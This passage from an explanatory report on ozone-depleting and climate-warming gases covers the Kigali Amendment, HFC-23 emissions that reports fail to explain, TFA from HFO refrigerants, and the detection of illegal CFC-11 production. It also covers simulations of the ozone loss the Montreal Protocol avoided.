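| HFO-1234yf | 10–14 days | 0 | under 1 | about 3 |

The warming figure for HCFC-22 comes from Cooling Post, a trade publication, and those for HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf come from *The Rising Threat of HFOs and TFA to Health and the Environment* (2022), a report by an advocate of other refrigerants. Scientists occasionally revise such figures, but the revisions are small compared with the differences between the gases.

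Few products went through all four. Car makers switched from CFC-12 straight to HFC-134a, and later to HFO-1234yf. Some manufacturers abandoned these chemicals early. In 1993 the German company Foron, working with Greenpeace, began selling refrigerators that ran on isobutane, a hydrocarbon that does not harm ozone and has little effect on the climate. Isobutane is flammable, and American regulators did not allow it in new household refrigerators until 2011.

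### HCFCs have only just peaked

Governments called HCFCs "transitional" in 1990 and agreed two years later to phase them out. Developing countries had much longer to do so, and the gases kept accumulating for three decades. *A decrease in radiative forcing and equivalent effective chlorine* (Western and colleagues, 2024) found that the chlorine in HCFCs peaked in 2021 at about 322 parts per trillion, five years earlier than most recently projected. That was about an eighth of the chlorine in all the gases that the Montreal Protocol controls. The decline that followed was the first since measurements began in the late 1970s, according to the University of Bristol's *The last ozone-layer damaging chemicals to be phased out are finally falling*.

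By 2023 the total chlorine in HCFCs had dropped by less than 1%, Scripps Institution of Oceanography reports. Most of this chlorine is in HCFC-22, which would lose about 8% of its stock a year if emissions stopped. The total fell by less than 0.5% a year, so new emissions were still replacing more than nine-tenths of the loss. The decline should speed up, because most production for ordinary uses is due to end by 2030, with small amounts allowed until 2040. Even so, Cooling Post reports that the warming effect of HCFCs is not projected to return to its 1980 level until 2082.

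HCFCs were still a clear improvement on CFCs. A tonne of HCFC-22 does about 5% of the ozone damage of a tonne of CFC-12 and less than a fifth of the warming. The main drawback was a second transition, in which factories and households had to replace their HCFC equipment.

### The Kigali Amendment

A tonne of HFC-134a also warms the climate about 7.6 times less than a tonne of CFC-12. HFCs became a climate problem because people used more and more of them. Consumption was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), as HFCs replaced the older gases and more people bought air conditioners. At those rates, use would grow 7.6-fold in 15 to 21 years, cancelling the climate benefit of replacing CFC-12.

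In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to limit HFCs, the first gases controlled by the treaty that do not themselves deplete ozone. The limits weight each gas by its warming potential, so a country can start with the cheapest cuts, as it could with CFCs.

| Group | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
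| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The five African countries that had not were Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. That month, governments agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, to cover HCFCs and HFCs. Of this, $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent funds, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

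Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Emissions will fall later, because equipment already in use will keep leaking. Some of the early targets were easy to meet. China's environment ministry said in September 2026 that the country's HFC production had so far totalled the equivalent of 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide less than its limits allowed. The margin is probably that large partly because the treaty's baselines for developing countries include an allowance for the HCFCs they are giving up.

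The Ozone Secretariat estimates that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It puts the avoided warming at 0.1 °C by mid-century and up to 0.5 °C by 2100. The 0.5 °C figure is the top of the 0.3–0.5 °C range in the 2022 scientific assessment, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). That figure also depends on a forecast, which nobody can check, of how much cooling equipment people would have bought over eight decades. Officials sometimes say the benefit could reach 1 °C, but that number also includes the warming avoided by using more efficient equipment.

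### The by-product that did not go away

Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23 as a by-product, at about 2 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. HFC-23 warms the climate roughly 14,700 times as much as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne, and lasts for more than 200 years. Phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant does not stop HFC-23 production, because chemical companies also use HCFC-22 as a feedstock for plastics such as Teflon, and the treaty exempts that use. Total HCFC-22 production rose by 15% between 2019 and 2023.

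The Kigali Amendment requires factories to destroy their HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the treaty's panel of technical experts, adds up the reports for 2024. By those reports, factories generated 23,809 tonnes and released 1,003, so they captured or destroyed 96%. But measurements of the air imply emissions of about 14,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000. Reported releases and other known sources account for only 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes, which leaves about 10,000 tonnes unexplained. That is equivalent to nearly 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about a tenth of all HFC emissions in 2020.

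Reported and measured emissions of HFC-23 agreed well for 20 years, according to Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*. For part of that time, a UN carbon-credit scheme paid for the destruction of HFC-23 in developing countries and verified it. A gap opened in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes within five years. Over the same period, a few developing countries reported destroying or reusing over 15,000 tonnes more. If they had done so, measured emissions should have dropped steeply, but they rose.

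The simplest explanation is that factories destroyed less than they reported. An unknown source that happened to start growing in 2015 could also explain the gap, but TEAP looked for one and found none large enough. Measurements from South Korea suggest that eastern China released 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported about 900 for the whole country. That would account for about 40% of the gap. In November 2026, governments responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

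### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

HFO-1234yf has been in almost all new cars since 2017. Its short life solves the climate problem, but breaking down a molecule does not always make it harmless. Hydroxyl splits the double bond and leaves a fragment that reacts with water in clouds:

CF₃COF + H₂O → CF₃COOH + HF

The first product is trifluoroacetic acid, or TFA, which falls in rain. Its three carbon–fluorine bonds are so strong that no known natural process destroys it in water at an appreciable rate. A molecule of TFA weighs almost exactly as much as one of HFO-1234yf, so each tonne of the refrigerant that leaks becomes about a tonne of TFA.

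HFC-134a forms TFA too, but most of its molecules break down without forming it. The University of Bristol's *Replacement ‘climate-friendly’ car refrigerant linked to rising forever chemical pollution in Europe* describes a 2026 study that compared HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf in a model of the atmosphere. Emissions of HFC-134a are about 22 times as large, yet HFO-1234yf may already produce up to three-quarters as much TFA, or up to about 16 times as much per tonne emitted. Part of that per-tonne difference is timing, since only about 7% of the HFC-134a in the air breaks down each year. Because HFO-1234yf breaks down close to where it leaks, it deposits up to 3.6 times as much TFA as HFC-134a in parts of Europe.

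These estimates are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much TFA forms from HFC-134a or how much HFO-1234yf leaks from cars. *Increasing and Widespread Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid from Global Emissions of HFO-1234yf* (2026), which compiles the first worldwide inventory of those leaks, calls them poorly constrained. The link between refrigerants and TFA is more certain. Lancaster University's *CFC replacements behind hundreds of thousands of tonnes of global ‘forever chemical’* reports that CFC replacements explain virtually all the TFA in Arctic ice, which is far from the farms and factories that are the other likely sources.

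How much this matters depends on whether TFA is harmful at the levels people will encounter. Rayne Holland, who led the Bristol study, said that a committee of the European Chemicals Agency concluded in June 2026 that TFA may impair fertility and damage unborn children. That conclusion is about what TFA can do at some dose and does not establish that present levels in water are dangerous.

TFA would be much harder to reverse than the warming from HFC-134a. If the world stopped releasing HFC-134a, half of it would be gone in ten years. TFA has almost no removal term, so the one-box model reduces to

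M(t) = M₀ + Et

and ending emissions would only stop the stock from growing. Rivers and wells may clear as fresh water replaces old, but the acid moves on to the sea. A 2021 study found that replacing HFC-134a entirely with HFO-1234yf would increase the global burden of TFA 33-fold, according to SAE Media's *Inside the Quiet, Never-Ending Battle over Automotive Refrigerants*. No treaty limits HFOs. Making some of them also uses carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting feedstock that leaks more than governments had assumed, as Reimann and colleagues found.

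The switch to HFO-1234yf has probably done more good than harm so far, because the climate benefit is large and certain and the harm from TFA at today's levels is unproven. But it would be the hardest substitution in this chain to undo if it turned out to be a mistake. Carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons can do many of the same jobs without forming TFA, though carbon dioxide requires higher pressures and hydrocarbons can catch fire.

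### What replaced lead in gasoline

Lead ruins a catalytic converter by coating its platinum and palladium, which stops exhaust gases from reaching them, so cars with converters needed unleaded fuel. But lead had raised gasoline's octane rating, a measure of its resistance to knock, so refiners had to raise it another way.

Car makers made this easier by lowering engine compression starting with the 1971 models, since lower-compression engines can run on lower-octane fuel. Refiners supplied most of the octane still needed by expanding catalytic reforming, which rearranges petroleum molecules into aromatics, ring-shaped compounds that resist knock. By 1990, aromatics made up about 32% of American summer gasoline.

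Benzene, one of the aromatics, causes leukaemia. People breathe it at filling stations and in exhaust, and exhaust contains more of it when the fuel is rich in aromatics. Converters destroy most of the benzene before it leaves the car, so the risk was greatest where drivers put unleaded fuel into older cars without converters. Governments later limited the benzene in gasoline. American gasoline contained about 1.5% benzene in 1990, and since 2011 refiners have had to average no more than 0.62%. The European Union lowered its limit from 5% to 1% in 2000.

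MTBE, a compound made from methanol and a petroleum gas, caused a different problem. American refiners began adding it to gasoline in 1979 to raise octane. Its use grew sharply after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required extra oxygen in gasoline sold in the smoggiest cities, which MTBE supplied cheaply. MTBE is a much weaker additive than tetraethyllead, so refiners needed far more of it. A gallon of gasoline with 11% MTBE by volume contains about 300 grams of it, roughly a hundred times the weight of lead in a gallon in the early 1970s.

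Gasoline had always leaked from underground tanks, but most of its ingredients do not travel far because soil holds them or microbes break them down. MTBE dissolves easily in water, hardly sticks to soil and breaks down slowly, so it spread well beyond the leaks. It makes water taste like turpentine at a few tens of parts per billion. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, shut MTBE-contaminated wells that had supplied about half its drinking water. California banned MTBE from 2004, and most refiners elsewhere in the country replaced it with ethanol in 2006, after Congress dropped the oxygen requirement.

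Replacing lead was still a large net gain. Leaded gasoline had permanently harmed millions of children, whereas MTBE contaminated particular water supplies, and there is only weak evidence that it injures people at the levels found there. Benzene is a proven danger, but regulators could reduce it by changing gasoline's formulation, without finding another additive. The damage from MTBE was also avoidable, because ethanol was available all along.

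### Did the substitutes or the rules come first?

In most of these cases someone had invented a substitute before governments acted, but companies produced it on a large scale only afterwards. Refiners had used catalytic reforming since the 1940s, and General Motors had passed over ethanol and other additives in favour of lead in the 1920s. Both reforming and ethanol stayed secondary until EPA limited lead. Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants of new cars in 1970, before any manufacturer had a catalytic converter ready for mass production.

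HCFC-22 was in air conditioners decades before the Montreal Protocol, which helps explain why it spread so fast. DuPont also knew of HFC-134a before the treaty, but commercial production began only afterward. In 2006 the European Union decided to ban refrigerants with a warming potential above 150 from new car models, starting in 2011. HFC-134a was far over that limit, and chemical companies soon responded with HFO-1234yf, which met it.

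An available substitute also makes a rule easier to pass. The Ozone Secretariat notes that by 2016 many uses of HFCs had substitutes, which made limits on production practical. Progress has been slower for uses without them. Makers of asthma inhalers must show that a new propellant is safe for patients to breathe, and some aircraft fire-suppression systems still have no fully workable alternative. The final limits in the Kigali Amendment leave room for such uses by letting each country keep 15% or 20% of its HFC baseline.

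## How was continuing pollution detected?

In 2018 researchers reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, although the Montreal Protocol had required all countries to stop by 2010 and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The researchers inferred this because the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than known sources could explain.

### What made recovery measurable

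CFC-11 is easy to track. It has no known natural source, and it lasts long enough to spread around the world, so measurements at a few remote sites can represent the whole atmosphere.

It also helps if records begin before the damage or early in it. *Expanding the Watch*, a WMO article by Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero (2026), recounts how countries set up a global system for observing ozone in 1957. Farman and his colleagues could therefore compare the ozone hole with normal springs. The American blood lead survey began in 1976, early enough to record most of the decline. The Swedish lakes have no such early record.

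Two independent networks measure CFCs: one run by NOAA, and the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), which has operated since 1978. Their sites range from the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole, and both networks take measurements at a few of them, such as Mace Head in Ireland and Cape Grim in Tasmania. A faulty instrument or calibration error is unlikely to affect both networks in the same way.

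Measurements alone would show only that CFC-11 was falling. To know whether it was falling fast enough, scientists needed a predicted curve. They added the expected leaks from the bank, the CFC-11 still held in old foams and equipment, to a box model and predicted that the decline would become 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002 as the bank ran down.

### The CFC-11 anomaly

The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012. The decline then slowed to only 1.0 part per trillion a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*.

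The one-box equation converts these rates into emissions. The air held about 247 parts per trillion on average between 2002 and 2012. With the residence time of 57.5 years that the researchers used, the stratosphere would have removed 247/57.5, or 4.3 parts per trillion a year. The measured fall was only 2.1, so new emissions must have replaced the other 2.2. One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,400 tonnes, which gives

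2.2 × 24,400 ≈ 54,000 tonnes a year

Montzka and colleagues got the same figure from a model with more boxes. For 2014–2016 their model gave 67,000 tonnes, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

The decline could also have slowed because the stratosphere was destroying less CFC-11. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But when the researchers held emissions constant in the simulations, CFC-11 still fell faster than it had in reality, so winds could not explain the whole slowdown.

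The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres also pointed to new emissions. Most industry is in the northern hemisphere and air mixes slowly across the equator, so a gas that factories are still releasing is more concentrated in the north. The difference had been shrinking for years, but after 2012 it grew by 50%. In the simulations, it grew only if emissions rose.

Old foams were an unlikely source of the extra CFC-11 because they would have had to leak at twice their earlier rate. If demolition of old buildings were releasing the gas, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues concluded that unreported new production was the most likely explanation.

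### Finding the source

The first clue to the location came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from Asia in autumn. HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, had risen and fallen together there every autumn since 2009. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. A change in the winds was a poor explanation for this, because the other two gases had varied together all along.

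Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which region emissions came from. In 2019, Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used closer stations, in South Korea and Japan, to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. The rest remained unexplained because most of the world has no such stations nearby.

China began inspections in late 2018 and announced stricter enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their level before 2013. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the drop (±30 percentage points). At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 no longer varied with the other gases in autumn 2019.

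Enforcement is the most plausible cause of the fall, which came too early for the pandemic to explain. But inspectors found little CFC-11 production compared with the emissions scientists had measured, so the atmospheric record is much better evidence than the inspection results that production largely stopped.

### How long was the delay?

Air measurements detect only the gas that has escaped. The new CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which traps much of it for decades. Between 17% and 50% of the gas escapes during manufacture, depending on the type of foam, so the same emissions could come from different amounts of production. Estimates of the unreported production between 2013 and 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. By 2020, it had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank of CFC-11 still held in products.

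In *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (2019), Dhomse, Feng and colleagues modeled how the new CFC-11 production might affect the ozone layer. They repeated the weather of 2000 every year, so that differences between runs came only from chemistry. If the new production went into foam and ended over ten years, Antarctic ozone returned to its 1980 level two years late. If total CFC-11 emissions stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year indefinitely, the delay was 15 to 18 years, depending on how the researchers measured the hole.

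They ran these scenarios before anyone knew that emissions had fallen. The two-year delay came from about 45 parts per trillion of extra chlorine. A later estimate, which assumed that emissions would stay down, put the extra chlorine at under 60. In proportion, that is a delay of less than three years:

2 × 60/45 ≈ 2.7 years

EFCTC, the technical committee of Europe's fluorocarbon producers, thought the matter less serious. It supported an investigation but said that the extra emissions added only about 1% to stratospheric chlorine and would not significantly affect recovery even if they continued. That may be fair for the gas then escaping, but it leaves out the gas building up in foams, nearly all of which will eventually reach the air.

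### Leaks from legal production

The same networks also detected legal emissions. Governments had ended most uses of carbon tetrachloride by 2010, except as a feedstock for other chemicals, yet several tens of thousands of tonnes still entered the air each year. The treaty's negotiators had assumed that feedstock plants leaked only 0.5% of production. That rate was too low to explain the emissions, even after counting old landfills and by-product from PVC factories. Researchers eventually raised their estimate of the leak rate for carbon tetrachloride to 4.3%.

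For most other feedstocks, Reimann and colleagues use an emission rate of 3.6%. Of this, 2.5 percentage points escape while companies make the chemical, 0.5 during distribution, and 0.6 while they convert it into something else. The original assumption had seemed reasonable because companies lose money when they lose feedstock. As Luke Western, one of the researchers, says in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026), "people would essentially be leaking their profits".

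Feedstock use, which negotiators had also expected to decline, rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. This is partly because companies use carbon tetrachloride to make the newest refrigerants, called HFOs, and use HCFC-142b to make a plastic for electric-car batteries.

Reimann and colleagues projected what would happen at three rates of leakage, starting from total emissions in 2024 equivalent to 90,000 tonnes of CFC-11.

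| Feedstock leakage from 2024 | Total emissions in 2050, tonnes of CFC-11 equivalent | Mid-latitude EESC back at its 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (4.3% for carbon tetrachloride) | 63,000 | 2073 |
| 0.5% | 30,000 | 2066 |
| None | 15,000 | 2065 |

The delay is 7 years (range 6 to 11), the difference between the first two rows. It applies to EESC, the combined measure of chlorine and bromine. The study did not calculate a new date for ozone itself.

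The projection assumes that demand for most feedstocks stops growing after 2034. If demand for all of them kept growing at recent rates until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years.

Among other objections, EFCTC's *Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026) argues that the 163% rise is measured in tonnes, and that much of it was in HCFC-22, which does little damage per tonne. Weighted by ozone depletion potential, feedstock use was highest in 1993. This is a good reason not to read the 163% as a rise in damage, but it does not affect the projected delay, because Reimann and colleagues calculate each gas's effect separately.

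EFCTC also questions the leakage rates. The 3.6% is the middle of a range from 1.5% to 6.1%, and an earlier estimate, based on methyl chloroform, was 2%. But the ocean now releases some of the methyl chloroform it once absorbed, and this accounts for perhaps 30% of the emissions that scientists infer from the air. Removing that share would lower the 2% to 1.4%. Leakage may therefore be well below 3.6%, which would shorten the delay, but even 1.4% is nearly three times what the negotiators assumed.

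Companies in the European Union reported losing 0.03% of their feedstock in 2024. If that is accurate, plants elsewhere could leak far less than they do. But the EU handles under 5% of the world's feedstock, and the figure comes from the companies' own reports. Official reports of HFC-23 emissions have been far lower than estimates based on air measurements.

### The shrinking network

In September 2026, WMO warned that the global network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). These stations measure ozone itself and are mostly separate from the sites where NOAA and AGAGE sample CFCs, so losing them would not directly make another illegal factory harder to detect.

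The ozone network has more than 50 Dobson and 85 Brewer spectrophotometers, which measure ozone in the atmosphere above them from the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground. Many are old. Brewers need recalibrating every two years and Dobsons every five, often with money from voluntary funds. A centre in Japan that supported calibration for Asia and the south-west Pacific has closed, which Dulguerov and colleagues call a significant risk to monitoring in those regions.

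Satellites cover nearly the whole planet, but scientists use the ground stations to check them. If a satellite's readings drifted by 1%, the error would be about 3 Dobson units where the ozone layer has average thickness. That is three times the global ozone loss caused by dichloromethane. With too few ground stations, scientists could mistake a drift like this for recovery, or miss a real thinning of the same size. They would still see the Antarctic hole because it is so deep.

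For the gases, the main weakness is in locating the source of emissions. After the CFC-11 discovery, the treaty's scientific panel concluded that regional monitoring was too sparse to identify the sources of unexpected emissions. The remote sites can detect a large new source of a long-lived gas anywhere in the world, but slowly. An extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year slows the gas's decline by about 0.5 parts per trillion a year. The rate of decline already varied by about 0.3 from year to year, so it took several years of data to confirm that emissions had increased.

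A smaller source could escape notice. A factory that released 2,000 tonnes a year would change the global rate by only 0.08 parts per trillion, about a quarter of the usual variation. A station downwind might detect it within months, but much of the world, particularly the Global South, has few such stations. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed building more but could not agree on matters such as how host countries would operate them. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they adopted no decision.

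## How bad could ozone loss have become?

If production of CFCs and similar gases had kept growing by 3% a year, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065, according to a simulation led by NASA scientists. Governments would almost certainly have acted before then, but even a delay of ten or twenty years would have done lasting damage. If industry had used bromine in place of chlorine, severe losses might have occurred before anyone could explain them.

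### The world avoided

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a future without any limits on ozone-depleting substances, which they called the "world avoided". Their model linked chemistry, sunlight and winds, so ozone loss could change temperatures and winds, which could in turn affect ozone. The table combines their figures with details from NASA Earth Observatory.

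| Simulated year | Result |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 17% of global ozone gone since 1980, with a yearly hole over the Arctic as well as the Antarctic |
| 2040 | Ozone below 220 Dobson units, the threshold for an ozone hole, around the world |
| 2053–2058 | Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere falls to almost nothing |
| 2065 | 67% of global ozone gone, leaving an average below 110 Dobson units |

The South Pole station measured 105 Dobson units at the lowest point of the 2026 ozone hole. In the simulation, the global average ends up close to that.

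By 2060 the sunburning radiation in northern mid-latitude summers more than doubles. The UV index, which measures how strongly sunlight burns skin, eventually reaches 30 at noon, and NASA counts 10 as extreme today. At some short wavelengths the increase is as much as 10,000-fold, because the light that gets through depends exponentially on the ozone overhead:

fraction getting through = e^(−kN)

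Here N is the amount of ozone and k is how strongly it absorbs that wavelength. If a full ozone layer lets through one part in a million of the light at that wavelength, a layer with a third of the ozone lets through the cube root of a millionth, or one part in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as much.

### Why the loss speeds up

Over Antarctica, the main ozone-destroying cycle runs at a rate proportional to the square of the chlorine monoxide (ClO) concentration. For years, ClO increased by more than 4% annually, so ozone loss increased by about 8% annually, as the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen explains in *The Ozone Hole* (2004). The stratosphere came to hold about six times its natural amount of chlorine, which made the loss about 36 times as fast.

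The simulated collapse over the tropics involves a second feedback, through temperature. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing ultraviolet light, so the stratosphere cools as ozone disappears. In the model, the temperature changes also strengthen a slow circulation in which air rises over the tropics and sinks nearer the poles. Rising air expands and cools, so the faster rise cools the tropical stratosphere further. Eventually it gets cold enough for the kind of clouds that now form only near the poles. Reactions on the surfaces of these clouds turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone, and the ozone is gone within about five years.

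Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere hardly changes until about 2053. Someone monitoring only the ozone there would have had almost no warning, although falling temperatures might have given some.

The collapse surprised the researchers. Richard Stolarski, a member of the team, told NASA that they had not expected the tropical stratosphere to get cold enough for clouds to form, and that the quantities might not be exactly right. The date of the collapse is probably the least certain result, because an error of a few degrees in the model's temperatures could shift it by years. The 17% loss by 2020 is easier to believe because it does not depend on clouds forming where none have been observed.

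### Damage to plants

Ultraviolet light also harms plants, which take carbon dioxide out of the air. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much less carbon plants would have stored if CFC use had kept growing. It used a different atmospheric model from Newman's but also assumed growth of 3% a year, according to UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*.

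Without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century. That would have added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and caused another 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. Each part per million contains about 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon, so 325 billion tonnes would add about 153 parts per million if it all stayed in the air. The lower estimate of 115 implies that the oceans would absorb roughly a quarter of the carbon.

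Young told Eos that around 2100, plants in the simulation take up only 15% as much carbon as they do in a world with the treaty. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, so they would have warmed the climate further. CEEDS's *The beneficial climate impact of the Montreal Protocol through protecting plants* puts the total extra warming by 2100 at 2.5 °C, of which 1.7 °C comes directly from the gases.

The estimate for plants depends heavily on the assumption that ultraviolet light would keep reducing growth at levels much higher than those tested. Young and colleagues took the size of the effect from published experiments, and in one version growth falls by 3% for every 10% increase in ultraviolet light. The loss would have been smaller if hardier species had replaced the most sensitive ones, or larger if plants had died outright above some level. The estimate of warming from the gases themselves is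 more certain because it doesn't depend on how plants respond.

### Would emissions have kept growing?

NASA Earth Observatory says emissions were growing by 3% a year just before regulation. The longer-term trend is less clear, because reported production of the two main CFCs grew by about 6% a year between 1982 and 1987 but was still slightly below its 1974 level in 1987.

Growth of 3% a year from 1974 would have multiplied production almost 15-fold by 2065. For CFC-11 and CFC-12, that is about 12 million tonnes a year, or 1.2 kilograms per person in a world of ten billion people. Rich countries used roughly that much per person in the 1980s, so the total is not far-fetched.

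The simulation assumes that nobody would have responded to the damage, which is much harder to believe. Production keeps growing for decades after a hole opens over the Arctic and sunburn becomes far more common in every large city. In reality, the main industrial countries stopped making CFCs within eleven years of Farman's report on the Antarctic hole. Young hoped that "we never would have reached the catastrophic world as we simulated", according to Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*.

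A slower or weaker response is more plausible. The 1995 Nobel Prize press release says the treaty negotiations lacked real urgency until the discovery of the hole, eleven years after the warning. The market alone would probably not have ended CFC use, because the substitutes cost more. Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021) reports that Young and colleagues suggest using ozone depletion to study the "delay or dilution" of a global policy.

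The one-box model gives a rough idea of both. Rowland reported that CFC-11 in the northern hemisphere rose from 170 parts per trillion in 1979 to 250 in 1987, or 10 a year. The stratosphere was destroying nearly 5 a year by the end of that period, so emissions must have been adding about 15. If emissions E₀ then grow at a rate g, the stock becomes

M(t) = M₀e^(−t/τ) + E₀(e^(gt) − e^(−t/τ)) / (g + 1/τ)

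The table applies this to CFC-11, with a residence time of 52 years.

| Emissions after 1987 | CFC-11 in 2020, parts per trillion | CFC-11 in 2065, parts per trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 3% a year | 785 | 3,070 |
| Grow 1% a year | 570 | 1,060 |
| Stay constant | 500 | 660 |
| Halve at once, then stay constant | 320 | 360 |

With constant emissions, the air would contain less CFC-11 in 2065 than it would in 2020 with 3% growth, so ozone loss would probably be closer to the simulation's 17% than to its 67%. With 1% growth, CFC-11 would not reach the level associated with the tropical collapse until about 2130. The most extreme results therefore depend on growth continuing for many decades. But halving emissions, as governments first agreed to do in 1987, would still have left CFC-11 rising in 2065. The decisions in 1990 and 1992 to end production allowed the amount in the air to shrink.

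Delay is expensive because the stock has to fall again after it has grown. If r is the yearly growth rate of the stock, each year of delay postpones its return to any earlier level by

1 + rτ years

Atmospheric CFC-11 was growing by about 4% a year in 1987, so each year's delay in stopping emissions would have set back recovery by about three years. If emissions had grown by 3% a year until 2010 and then stopped, CFC-11 would have returned to its 1987 level around 2053. If they had kept growing until 2020 before stopping, it would have returned to that level around 2080. Leaks from old refrigerators and foams would have made both dates later.

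### What if industry had used bromine?

Crutzen thought the world had escaped something worse than unchecked CFCs. An updated version of his 1995 Nobel lecture, printed in *Paul J. Crutzen* (Crutzen and Brauch, 2016), has a section called "And Things Could Have Been Much Worse". In it, he imagined that the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He wrote that there would then have been "a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and at all seasons during the 1970s".

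Most chlorine attacks ozone only after polar clouds release it from hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Chlorine atoms form hydrogen chloride by reacting with methane, but bromine atoms hardly react with methane, and sunlight quickly breaks up bromine nitrate. Bromine therefore stays mostly in forms that destroy ozone, even without clouds or extreme cold. Crutzen described it as almost a hundred times as dangerous as chlorine, atom for atom. Montzka and colleagues count each bromine atom as equivalent to 60 to 65 chlorine atoms in destroying ozone.

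A simple calculation supports his date. In 1971 the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 70 parts per trillion of CFC-11. Suppose that this had been a gas equally long-lived, but with one bromine atom in each molecule. Once all of it had broken up in the stratosphere, it would have done as much damage as

70 × 60 = 4,200 parts per trillion of chlorine

Ozone-destroying power over Antarctica actually peaked at 4,151 in 2001. The world would have reached that level thirty years earlier, and ozone would have been destroyed in every season.

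But swapping chlorine for bromine also changes how long the molecules last. Sunlight breaks carbon–bromine bonds more easily than carbon–chlorine bonds, so molecules with several bromine atoms often last only a few years, and many would never reach the stratosphere. Some compounds with a single bromine atom last longer, such as halon-1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, which stays in the air for about 70 years. Bromine's weight of 60 relative to chlorine might also be too high for a world without CFCs, because part of bromine's effect comes from a cycle in which it reacts with chlorine monoxide (ClO), which would be scarcer in that world.

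Whether industry could have taken this path is conjecture. Crutzen gave no evidence that any company came close to basing refrigerants or spray cans on bromine. Bromine is much scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so Midgley and his colleagues had good commercial reasons to avoid it. Chlorine was also much safer for the ozone layer, but that wasn't why they chose it. Crutzen pointed out that nobody had worried about releasing either element into the atmosphere before 1974.

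He also suggested that the loss would have come before scientists had the knowledge to identify the problem or the techniques to measure it. He was probably right about the knowledge, since the discovery of chlorine's catalytic role was still new in 1973. His claim about measurement is more doubtful, because the ozone stations set up from 1957 would have recorded a large loss. Scientists might then have watched the ozone layer thin for several years without knowing which product to ban.

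### How the warning came about

The warning that came in 1974 began with the electron-capture detector, invented by the British scientist James Lovelock. It can find traces of certain gases at a few parts per trillion and is especially sensitive to CFC-11. Lovelock detected CFC-11 in the air near his home in western Ireland, and then in every sample from a voyage to Antarctica on the research ship *Shackleton* in 1971. The atmosphere held about as much CFC-11 as factories had ever made. Almost none of it had been destroyed, so the gas had to stay in the air for a long time.

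Rowland heard of these findings by chance during a coffee break at a scientific meeting, according to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*. He specialized in radioactivity, and the US Atomic Energy Commission paid for his research. In 1973 it let him study what happened to CFC-11, provided that he took some of the money from his existing work. Molina joined him later that year and chose the subject from several on offer. Neither had significant experience of atmospheric chemistry.

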